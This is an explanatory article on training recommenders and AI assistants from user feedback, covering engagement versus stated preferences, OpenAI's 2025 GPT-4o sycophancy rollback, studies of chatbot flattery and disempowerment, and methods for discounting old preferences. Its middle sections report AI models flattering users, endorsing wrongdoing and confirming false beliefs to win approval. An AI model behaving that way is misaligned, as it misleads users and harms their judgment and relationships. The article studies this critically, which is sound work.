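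The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise do. If the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 6, its choice score of 4.5 beats the documentary's. A popular science show with 5 for both values would score 5, so the user would choose it over gambling. But if the user is a student who ought to be revising for an exam, the alternative has an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of only 1. Revision scores 3.25, so even the documentary would draw the student away from it. The platform would do better to recommend something less tempting, or nothing.

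Anwar and colleagues tested this approach on 1,000 simulated users. It gave them more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone, even when the algorithm had to estimate the values from past data. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the test shows only that the approach works if the model is right. The approach also did best in a test based on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but that data contained no clicks, so Anwar and colleagues had to simulate them.

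### Comparing engagement with what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the person, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

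Overall, participants rated the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues also found that the ranking's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. The extra time therefore came with little extra approval overall and less approval of the political tweets. Both differences in approval are small, though, and the overall result gives no reason to think engagement is worthless as evidence.

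The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement ranking, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that participants would have welcomed. The survey recorded what people wanted just after reading a tweet, which is a momentary preference. Some of them might not endorse a one-sided feed if they thought about it.

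Some kinds of engagement also reflect people's values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Those posts generally matched the users' values (a correlation of 0.30), but the ones the feed was more likely to promote tended slightly the other way (−0.15). People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did (a correlation of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), perhaps because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The finding about replies is tentative, because the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people and fewer than a tenth of the recorded actions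 were replies.

### Aspirational answers

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their statements, because people don't always do what they say. They may give a researcher the answer they think is expected, or answer as the person they would like to be. Someone might ask for more foreign news and then never read it, and a recommender that relied on that request would fill their feed with articles they skip.

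This could explain part of the Twitter result, because participants may have been embarrassed to ask for angry political tweets. But they also favoured tweets from their own side and tolerated hostility towards the other side, which seems unlikely if they were trying to make a good impression.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this pressure by asking people to choose for someone else. They recruited 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. Each participant put together a news feed for a fictional person. The feeds drew on more reliable sources than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Participants didn't have to admit to their own tastes, but people may choose worthier material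 for others than they want for themselves. The study also excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) gives better evidence for trusting what people say. A person's guess at how they would rate a particular film predicted their later rating better than all of a film recommender's signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. The comparison with the recommender may somewhat overstate people's advantage, because it had already ranked most of the films among its top hundred for that person, and its predictions for them barely differed. Summaries of a person's earlier guesses could not replace a new one, so a platform should ask about the specific items it might recommend.

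A platform can predict that someone will like a film without being able to predict whether they will choose to watch it. Anwar and colleagues mention that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

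## What happens when AI assistants are trained on immediate ratings

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is a more deliberate judgment than a click. But people often give it straight after reading, before they have checked the answer or acted on it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on these judgments.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version showed strong *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,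 which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no test that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data may be only partly responsible for the sycophancy.

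Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users liked the update, and most other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test offered little protection because it too relied on thumbs-ups, side-by-side choices and usage, and a model that has learned to win immediate approval should do well on those measures whether or not its advice has improved.

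In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on having "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

### How one extra reward can tip the total

OpenAI's posts don't give the weights it used, but made-up numbers show how a new signal can change a model's behaviour without outweighing the old one. Suppose a user announces that they are leaving their job to put their savings into a café. The model could give a candid answer about the risks or a flattering one about the user's courage. If *s* is the share of the total reward that comes from predicted user approval, then

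total = (1 − s) × primary score + s × approval score

| Answer | Primary score | Approval score | Total when s = 25% | Total when s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher overall when approval makes up a quarter of the total and lower when it makes up 40%, although the primary score still has the larger weight. The ranking reverses at one third because the two answers are twice as far apart on approval (0.4) as on the primary score (0.2). A signal's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary between answers.

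Several changes that each look harmless can add up in the same way. At a 25% share, the candid answer leads by 0.05. A change that adds 0.03 to the flattering answer's score leaves the candid one ahead, so a developer who tests that change alone will see no problem. Two such changes add 0.06, which puts the flattering answer ahead. This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

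Training then turns a small lead in the scores into a large difference in behaviour. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. If *k* is the strength of that penalty, the best-scoring model multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in total score / k). Suppose *k* is 0.02 and the model originally gave the two answers equally often. The trained model then flatters the user about 8% of the time with a 25% share for approval, and about 88% of the time with a 40% share.

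### What earns a high rating

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for the features of AI answers that earn high ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important various qualities were to them in an AI's answers. They then held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participants rated the answers from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

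Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. For the same increase in relevance to the question, the difference was 3.7 points, and for lists and headings it was 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered the rating by 2.1 points, and words of caution made almost no difference. The survey had no questions about length, formatting or refusals.

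Rewarding length may be reasonable, since half of the answers had 57 words or fewer and the longer ones may have told people more. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, length added only 1.8 points. But participants perceived longer answers as more factual, and the analysis didn't measure whether they were. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to score padded answers as if they were well informed.

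Chen and colleagues also tested whether people reward the qualities they say they care about. They first measured those qualities from the text, for example by counting names and numbers as a sign of factual answers. Across seven measures of this kind, people's stated priorities had almost no effect on their ratings. But people did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants saw as strong on the quality they themselves cared about. Most of the text measures corresponded only weakly to what readers perceived, so the first result is poor evidence that people misreport their priorities.

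People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but how people ranked the surveyed qualities didn't predict the weight they gave length. Still, personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of participants in general improved them by 1.11 points. Half of the participants had held six conversations or fewer, which is too few to estimate one person's tastes accurately.

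### Agreement and approval

Unlike a preference for long answers, which does little harm, a preference for agreement can matter a good deal when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

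Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, the people who received endorsement felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would favour the endorsing chatbot, which left people less willing to make amends.

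But the experiments don't show how much people like flattery, because they had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore compared telling people they were right with telling them they were wrong. In the experiment on real conflicts, the chatbot had only the participant's side of the story, and some of the people it criticised may have done nothing wrong and had good reason to give it a low rating.

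Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. Participants enjoyed the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The model with no special instructions had much the same effects as the affirming chatbot.

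Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found little difference in how people rated ordinary and sycophantic versions. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, and first tested how accurate it remained when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. Its accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% with instructions to be highly sycophantic. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or drafts of their own emails with one of the versions. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The tasks gave them little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because the policy questions were matters of opinion and the emails required few facts. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably between the versions.

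There is also evidence that people can like a chatbot less when it agrees with them too much. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Their ordinary chatbot was already biased, offering 63% more arguments for the choice a person was leaning towards than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

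These results are consistent with each other if approval rises as an assistant moves from criticism to mild support, then levels off or falls. Ordinary chatbots already seem to be near the point where approval peaks. The GPT-4o test looks like an exception, since its users liked the more sycophantic version, but they may have liked something else about the update.

The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research by Sun and Wang in which effusive agreement made a chatbot seem less genuine. When the chatbot shifted its opinions towards the user's without compliments, many participants found it more authentic. Immediate ratings may therefore discourage obvious flattery while encouraging subtler agreement, which users are less likely to notice.

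### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

These experiments recorded people's reactions soon after a conversation, but people might judge the advice differently a week later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. People sometimes return to a conversation to tell the assistant how its advice turned out.

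Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could *disempower* users by giving them false beliefs, distorting their value judgments or leading them to act against their own values. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018%.

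In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This held whether the potential disempowerment involved the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share fell well below average when there were signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values. For example, some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me".

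The data can't establish that people approve of such advice at first and change their minds after following it, because the high and low ratings come from different conversations. The classifier also used expressions of regret as one sign that people had acted against their values, so a low average rating in that group is to be expected.

Sharma and colleagues mention other limits. The classifier makes mistakes, people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and regret goes unrecorded if the user never tells the assistant about it. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. Some of the high ratings may also be deserved, since the "moderate" category includes people who regularly ask what they should do and may get good advice. Still, the ratings show that a developer can't rely on thumbs-downs to flag these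 conversations, because most of the people in them seem content at the time.

The researchers also checked whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from samples of increasing size. Larger samples give the reward model more influence over the result, but the proportion of disempowering answers barely changed. This reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was less biased than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage disempowering answers either.

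### Changing what the rating asks

An immediate rating can measure something other than how pleasing an answer is. In Hall and Hart's experiment, the affirming chatbot would rate higher if people were asked what they had enjoyed, but the challenging one would rate higher if they were asked what they had learned.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change of question. They retrained four small language models to be less directive about personal matters, so that someone wondering whether to do a PhD might get information or questions to consider instead of a verdict. They then showed each of 198 people ten pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from an original model and the other from its retrained version. One group chose the answer they would prefer, and picked the less directive answer 46% of the time. The other group chose as if they wanted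 to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation, and picked the less directive answer 53% of the time.

The difference is small, seven choices in every hundred, and both groups were close to an even split. The 53% figure is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the test appears to treat all the choices as independent even though each person made ten. Participants were judging answers to other people's questions. The retraining also lowered the models' scores on an automatic measure of quality, so some people may have chosen the original answers simply because they were better.

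If the difference is real, though, it could affect training. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 46% share puts the less directive answer 0.16 points behind, while a 53% share puts it 0.12 points ahead. As the café example showed, training can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. But the researchers gave the second group its goal, so the result doesn't show how many people want to reason for themselves.

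*LLMs as Oracles* analysed chat histories donated by 52 people and showed each of them how often they had asked an AI to judge or decide for them. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to do it less, though they may have been happy with each answer when they received it.

### What immediate ratings measure well

People can judge some qualities of an answer as soon as they have read it, such as whether it addresses their question, whether it makes sense and whether the assistant refused to help. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that ratings reflect these qualities. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings also come from the person who asked the question rather than from a paid annotator.

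Immediate ratings also suit tone, length and layout, where what the user wants now is usually the right target. They are much weaker evidence about a medical claim the user can't check or advice whose effects will take months to appear. For those, developers need other evidence, such as expert checks or *hindsight feedback*, which users give after seeing what followed or a simulation of it.

### What developers have changed

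OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing and to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. These measures should make it easier to catch a model like the April version. They don't settle how much users' approval should count in training, and OpenAI doesn't explain in either of its posts how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

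Developers also now rely less exclusively on human ratings. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from written principles, although human feedback is still central. Fortune (2026) reported in March that none of the companies whose models Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested had commented directly on the findings.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. But Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Telling it to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%, so some of its default agreement was avoidable.

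Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with advice that people come to regret, but it would do less for people who never realise that anything went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received more thumbs-ups than average, and most of these users went on believing what the assistant had confirmed. Someone whose assistant agrees that the neighbours are spying on them may be just as satisfied with that answer a year later.

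## How much weight a reward model should give to recent feedback

A developer who has collected ratings for years must decide how much the old ones should count. Old ratings may describe a taste the person no longer has. But recent ratings are scarce, and people answer inconsistently, so a system that relied only on the newest ones would change its estimate whenever someone was tired or distracted. The *forgetting rate* is how fast a learning system reduces the weight of older feedback. The best forgetting rate for estimating what a person prefers today depends on how quickly the preference changes and how noisy the ratings are.

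### Windows and fading weights

Suppose a meal-planning app asks Alice every evening how much she would enjoy a salad. Her answers vary around her actual liking with a variance of 1, so a typical answer is off by about one point. Her liking also changes by a random step each day, with a variance of 0.01, so a typical step is about a tenth of a point. Over 100 days, these steps typically produce a net change of about one point.

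The simplest approach is a *sliding window*, which averages the latest ratings and discards the rest. A longer window reduces the error from noise but adds error from ratings that are out of date. For Alice, the average squared errors are:

| Ratings averaged | Error from noise | Error from old ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
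| 50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The best window is 17 ratings. Its drawback is that the oldest rating in it counts as much as today's, then stops counting a day later.

*Exponential weighting* multiplies a rating's weight by a fixed number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of age. With daily ratings and a γ of 0.95, yesterday's rating has a weight of 0.95, one from ten days ago has 0.60, and one from 50 days ago has 0.08. In a long record the weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ), which in this case equals 20 ratings at full weight. This total, called the *effective memory*, is only a rough guide to how far back the system uses ratings, because those older than the latest 20 still carry about 36% of the weight.

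The app doesn't need to store the old ratings. It can keep a single estimate and update it after each answer:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new rating − old estimate)

Here K is 1 − γ. If the estimate is 6 and Alice answers 8, a K of 0.05 moves the estimate to 6.1.

### The best weight for a drifting preference

Statisticians call Alice's case a random walk observed with noise, and a method called the Kalman filter gives the best K for it. Let Q be the variance of her daily step and R the variance of the noise in her answers. Let P be the app's uncertainty just before a new rating, measured as the variance of the error in its estimate. The best K, known as the *gain*, is the estimate's share of the combined uncertainty:

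K = P / (P + R)

When the estimate is much less certain than the rating, K is close to 1 and the app mostly follows the rating. When the rating is much noisier, K is close to 0 and the estimate barely moves.

Each rating reduces the uncertainty from P to PR / (P + R), which is the same as KR. Alice's liking then takes another step, which adds Q. The uncertainty before the next rating is therefore

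next P = PR / (P + R) + Q

After enough ratings, each new one removes as much uncertainty as the next step adds, and P stops changing. Setting the next P equal to P and multiplying through by P + R gives P² − QP − QR = 0. The positive solution is

P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

With an R of 1 and a Q of 0.01, P is about 0.105 and K is about 0.095. A rating's weight then halves roughly every seven new ratings. The average squared error after each rating is KR, or 0.095, compared with 0.11 for the best window.

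Now suppose Alice's appetite for salad changes by about one point a day, so that Q is 1. P rises to about 1.62 and K to about 0.62, so a rating loses more than half its weight by the next day. If she answers 8 when the estimate is 6, the app should raise the estimate to about 7.2. With the slower drift, it should raise it only to about 6.2.

K depends only on the ratio of Q to R, which Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls the signal-to-noise ratio. If Q is zero, Alice's liking is fixed and the best estimate is a plain average of all her answers. If R is zero, her latest answer is exactly right and the app can ignore the others.

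The gain, which is the weight given to a new rating, should start high for a new user. If the app knows nothing about Alice, her first rating sets the estimate. With a Q of 0.01, her second rating gets a weight of about 0.50, her third 0.34 and her tenth 0.13, and the weight levels off at 0.095. In a plain average, the weight keeps shrinking. After a year of daily ratings it is below 0.003, so the estimate would change very slowly even if Alice stopped liking salad altogether.

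In *The Role of Kalman Gain and Noise Covariance Selection on the Convergence*, Alyami and Das (2023) find the same levelling off in simulations. They recommend the random-walk model for short periods without a clear trend, but warn that it may not suit long-term behaviour. If Alice were steadily losing interest in salad, the estimate would always lag behind her actual interest.

### Measuring drift and noise

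The app has to estimate Q and R from the ratings. Noise tends to cancel out, because an unusually high answer is usually followed by a lower one, while real changes accumulate. In the slow-drift case, the average squared difference between two answers is 2R + Q, or 2.01, if they are a day apart, and 2R + 100Q, or 3, if they are 100 days apart. If Alice's liking were fixed, both figures would be 2. The app can therefore estimate R mainly from short intervals and Q from long ones.

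The formula assumes that errors in successive answers are independent. A week of flu could lower seven ratings in a row, and it would treat much of that dip as a real change.

Rough estimates of Q and R are usually good enough. In the slow-drift case, halving the best gain to 0.05 or doubling it to 0.2 raises the average squared error only moderately, to 0.12 or 0.13 respectively. Larger mistakes do more harm. If the app used the fast-drift gain of 0.62 on the slow-moving preference, the error would be 0.45, nearly five times the minimum. Using the slow-drift gain on the fast-moving preference would give more than seven times the minimum error. An assistant that applies one forgetting rate to all of Alice's preferences could make both mistakes, such as forgetting her dislike of coriander too quickly and her mood for music too slowly.

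### Discounting old comparisons

Chatbot training mostly uses comparisons between answers rather than ratings on a scale, but the same weighting works. Son and colleagues add it to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. An answer's implicit reward is higher the more likely the trained model is to give it, relative to the original model:

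r(answer) = τ × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

The constant τ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. (The full formula has another term, which cancels when two answers to the same question are compared.) For each comparison, DPO applies the Bradley–Terry penalty to the difference between the two implicit rewards. Non-stationary DPO, Son and colleagues' version, also multiplies the penalty by a weight that depends on the comparison's age:

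penalty = −γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here *t* is the step at which the person made the comparison and *T* is the present. Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Alice's twenty dinner choices from earlier, mostly salads in January and mostly burgers in June, produced a prediction of an even split when they all counted equally. With a γ of 0.8 per month, each January choice has a weight of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the model predicts that she will pick the burger 70% of the time. With a γ of 0.5, the prediction is 88%, close to her actual rate of 90% in June. But the lower γ also makes the prediction depend almost entirely on the ten choices from June. If June was an unusual month, the model would overestimate how often she usually picks burgers.

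To choose γ, Son and colleagues use a *variation budget*, B. This is an upper limit on the total distance that the true preference parameters travel over the whole record:

|θ₂ − θ₁| + |θ₃ − θ₂| + … + |θ_T − θ_(T−1)| ≤ B

The vector θ_t holds the parameters at step *t*. The budget allows one sudden jump, many small steps, or a change that later reverses, though a reversal uses up the budget twice. With *d* parameters and *T* steps, the recommended value is

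γ = 1 − (B / (dT))^½

More drift calls for a lower γ, which has the same effect as a higher Q in the Kalman filter. But the developer has to know B in advance, and real feedback doesn't include it.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's *regret*, meaning how much less reward the trained model earns, by today's preferences, than the best possible model of its kind. For *n* comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

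regret ≤ d × B^½ × n^(−¼)

With a fixed budget, halving this limit takes sixteen times as many comparisons. When preferences don't change, the limit for standard methods shrinks as n^(−½), so four times as many are enough. The proof covers a simplified class of models whose scores are linear in a set of features, and it assumes that every time step contributes some data.

The guarantee is also weak if people keep changing at a constant rate, because the total change, B, then grows with the length of the record, and the limit on regret rises as more data comes in. The limit shrinks only if B grows more slowly than the square root of the number of comparisons. With the Kalman filter, too, Alice's daily ratings never bring the app's uncertainty below a certain level while her tastes keep changing.

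### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with eight parameters and 100 time steps, with 20 comparisons at each step. The true parameters stayed at (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) for the first 33 steps. Over the next 33, they rotated a quarter-turn to (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and they stayed there for the remaining steps.

The vector has a length of 2, so its tip travels 2 × π/2 = π during the quarter-turn, and B is about 3.14. The formula then gives

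γ = 1 − (3.14 / (8 × 100))^½ ≈ 0.94

That is an effective memory of about 16 steps, or 320 comparisons. Comparisons made after the drift ended carry about 89% of the total weight.

In practice, the exact value of γ hardly mattered between 0.5 and 0.97. The trained model correctly predicted more than 80% of current preferences throughout that range, though lower values needed more training to reach the same accuracy. A γ of 0.97 corresponds to an effective memory of about 33 steps, almost exactly the time since the drift had stopped. Above 0.97, the method began to behave like ordinary DPO. Sliding windows also worked if they were short enough to exclude the drift, though training was slower and the results depended more on the window's length.

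The researchers then trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on three sets of comparisons with drift they had constructed:

- In the first set, one automatic scoring model chose the preferred answers up to a certain step and a different one chose them afterwards.
- In the second, the standard for choosing answers shifted from helpfulness to safety, either suddenly or gradually.
- In the third, survey opinions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.

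Non-stationary DPO predicted the latest preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. The gap was widest when most preferences had recently changed. If every preference reverses at step 81 of 100, the new preferences make up only 20% of the comparisons, so ordinary DPO learns the old ones. With a γ of 0.95, non-stationary DPO gives the new preferences about 65% of the weight, so it learns those instead.

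The advantage was smaller for gradual changes, at a little over 10 points for the shift from helpfulness to safety and nearly 10 for the survey opinions, where the discounted method scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference. When there was no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO.

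These results show that discounting can work when preferences really have changed, but not how often that happens, because nobody in the experiments changed their mind. In the tests of the shift from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also calculated γ from the step at which they had made the preferences change, which a developer would have to guess. The tests with two scoring models are more convincing in this respect because they used a γ of 0.95 throughout.

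### Forgetting only what has changed

Researchers later questioned whether a system should forget everything at the same rate. Someone who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tests a system that tries to forget only the preferences that have changed. The system repeatedly picks one of four chatbot answers to show a user and learns from the user's rating.

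The system keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user, using exponential weighting:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the latest error exceeds the running average, the system becomes less certain about answers like the one it got wrong, but not about other kinds. It then tries a wider range of answers where it is uncertain, especially for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly.

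The test used real ratings from PRISM, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with simulated drift. The researchers inverted the ratings of half the users, so that each one's favourite answers became their least favourite. The average ratings were:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Same system without forgetting | 0.616 |
| Uniform discount, γ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
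| Uniform discount, γ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

The finding that uniform forgetting was no better than not forgetting at all doesn't necessarily contradict Son and colleagues. The discount in this test applied to the system's confidence in its predictions, which determines how much it experiments, rather than to the old ratings themselves. The discount also counted interactions from all users together. One pass through the data contained about 3,700 interactions, so an effective memory of 100 or even 1,000 interactions would have faded before most users returned. The researchers tried only these two values of γ, which is too few to support their conclusion that there is "no middle ground".

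The evidence for selective forgetting is also limited. When the researchers changed preferences gradually instead of all at once, selective forgetting added only 0.002 to the average rating. In the main test, the system went through the same interactions ten times, although each user had supplied only about three interactions. After a single pass, the system had no statistically significant lead over one that always chose the answer it expected to do best.

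One result strongly supports updating of some kind. When the researchers inverted the ratings of three-quarters of the users, a model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for choosing at random. When preferences were stable, the selective system scored 0.681 and one that never experimented scored 0.684, so being ready for change lowered the score only slightly.

Other recent systems also avoid discounting feedback purely by age. *SPRInG* (2026) updates a user's personal model on interactions that seem new to the model, and keeps important older ones to train on again. *RAIE* (2026) warns that retraining a recommender from scratch can erase preferences that haven't changed, and is very expensive when the recommender is a large language model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers a person's current preferences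 from examples in its input, so developers don't have to retrain it after each change. The model also uses how long people take to choose, because their choices alone may not contain enough information.

Systems that respond to surprising feedback can still mistake noise for a change in preferences. Suppose PEARL's average error for a user is 0.1, and the user rates an answer 0.2 when the system predicted 0.9. The average error jumps to 0.52 after that one rating, whether the user's tastes have changed or they were in a bad mood.

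### Current preferences as the target

All these methods estimate what a person would choose or approve of now, and even a better estimate may be a poor guide to what the person values. Discounting older feedback also makes sense only when people have genuinely changed their minds, as Keswani and colleagues note. If some participants in their kidney study came to rely on fewer factors because they were tired, a low γ would train the model to imitate the choices they made while tired.

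*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) also raises the problem of people giving ratings before they know the consequences. Discounting older ratings does not solve this either, because this week's thumbs-ups are no better informed than last year's if users gave both before trying the advice.

Son and colleagues say they treat present preferences as the most important, and mention that their method could target a different date by discounting comparisons made before and after it. It predicts that Alice will pick the burger if the target is June and, just as confidently, the salad if the target is January. Someone still has to decide which month's preferences should determine her dinner tonight.

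## Telling a passing mood from a lasting change

Suppose Alice has rated salads 7 out of 10 for months, and tonight she gives one a 3. She may be having a bad evening, or she may have stopped liking salad. An app that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new rating, called the gain, has to update before there is enough evidence to tell which. With a gain of 0.1, the estimate drops only to 6.6, which is about right for a bad evening. But if Alice's taste has changed and she gives a 3 every day, the estimate will still be 4.9 after a week. A gain of 0.6 would bring it down to 3.3 in three days, but a single bad evening would lower it to 4.6. Any gain in between is a compromise between these two errors, because the size of the correction depends on how far the rating is from the estimate, not on how long the cause will last.

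### A slow preference and a fast-fading mood

One solution is to split what the app estimates into two parts that change at different speeds:

answer = lasting preference + mood + noise

The lasting preference moves in small steps, as before. A new mood begins every so often and then fades. If it halves each day, less than 1% is left after a week. Noise affects only a single answer.

Suppose the app's estimate of Alice's lasting preference is 7, with a variance of 0.8. Her mood on a given evening has a variance of 2.4, and the noise in each answer has a variance of 1.6. She answers 3, four points below that estimate. The best estimate divides the drop in proportion to the variances, attributing a sixth of it (0.67) to a change in her lasting preference, half (2) to her mood and the rest to noise.

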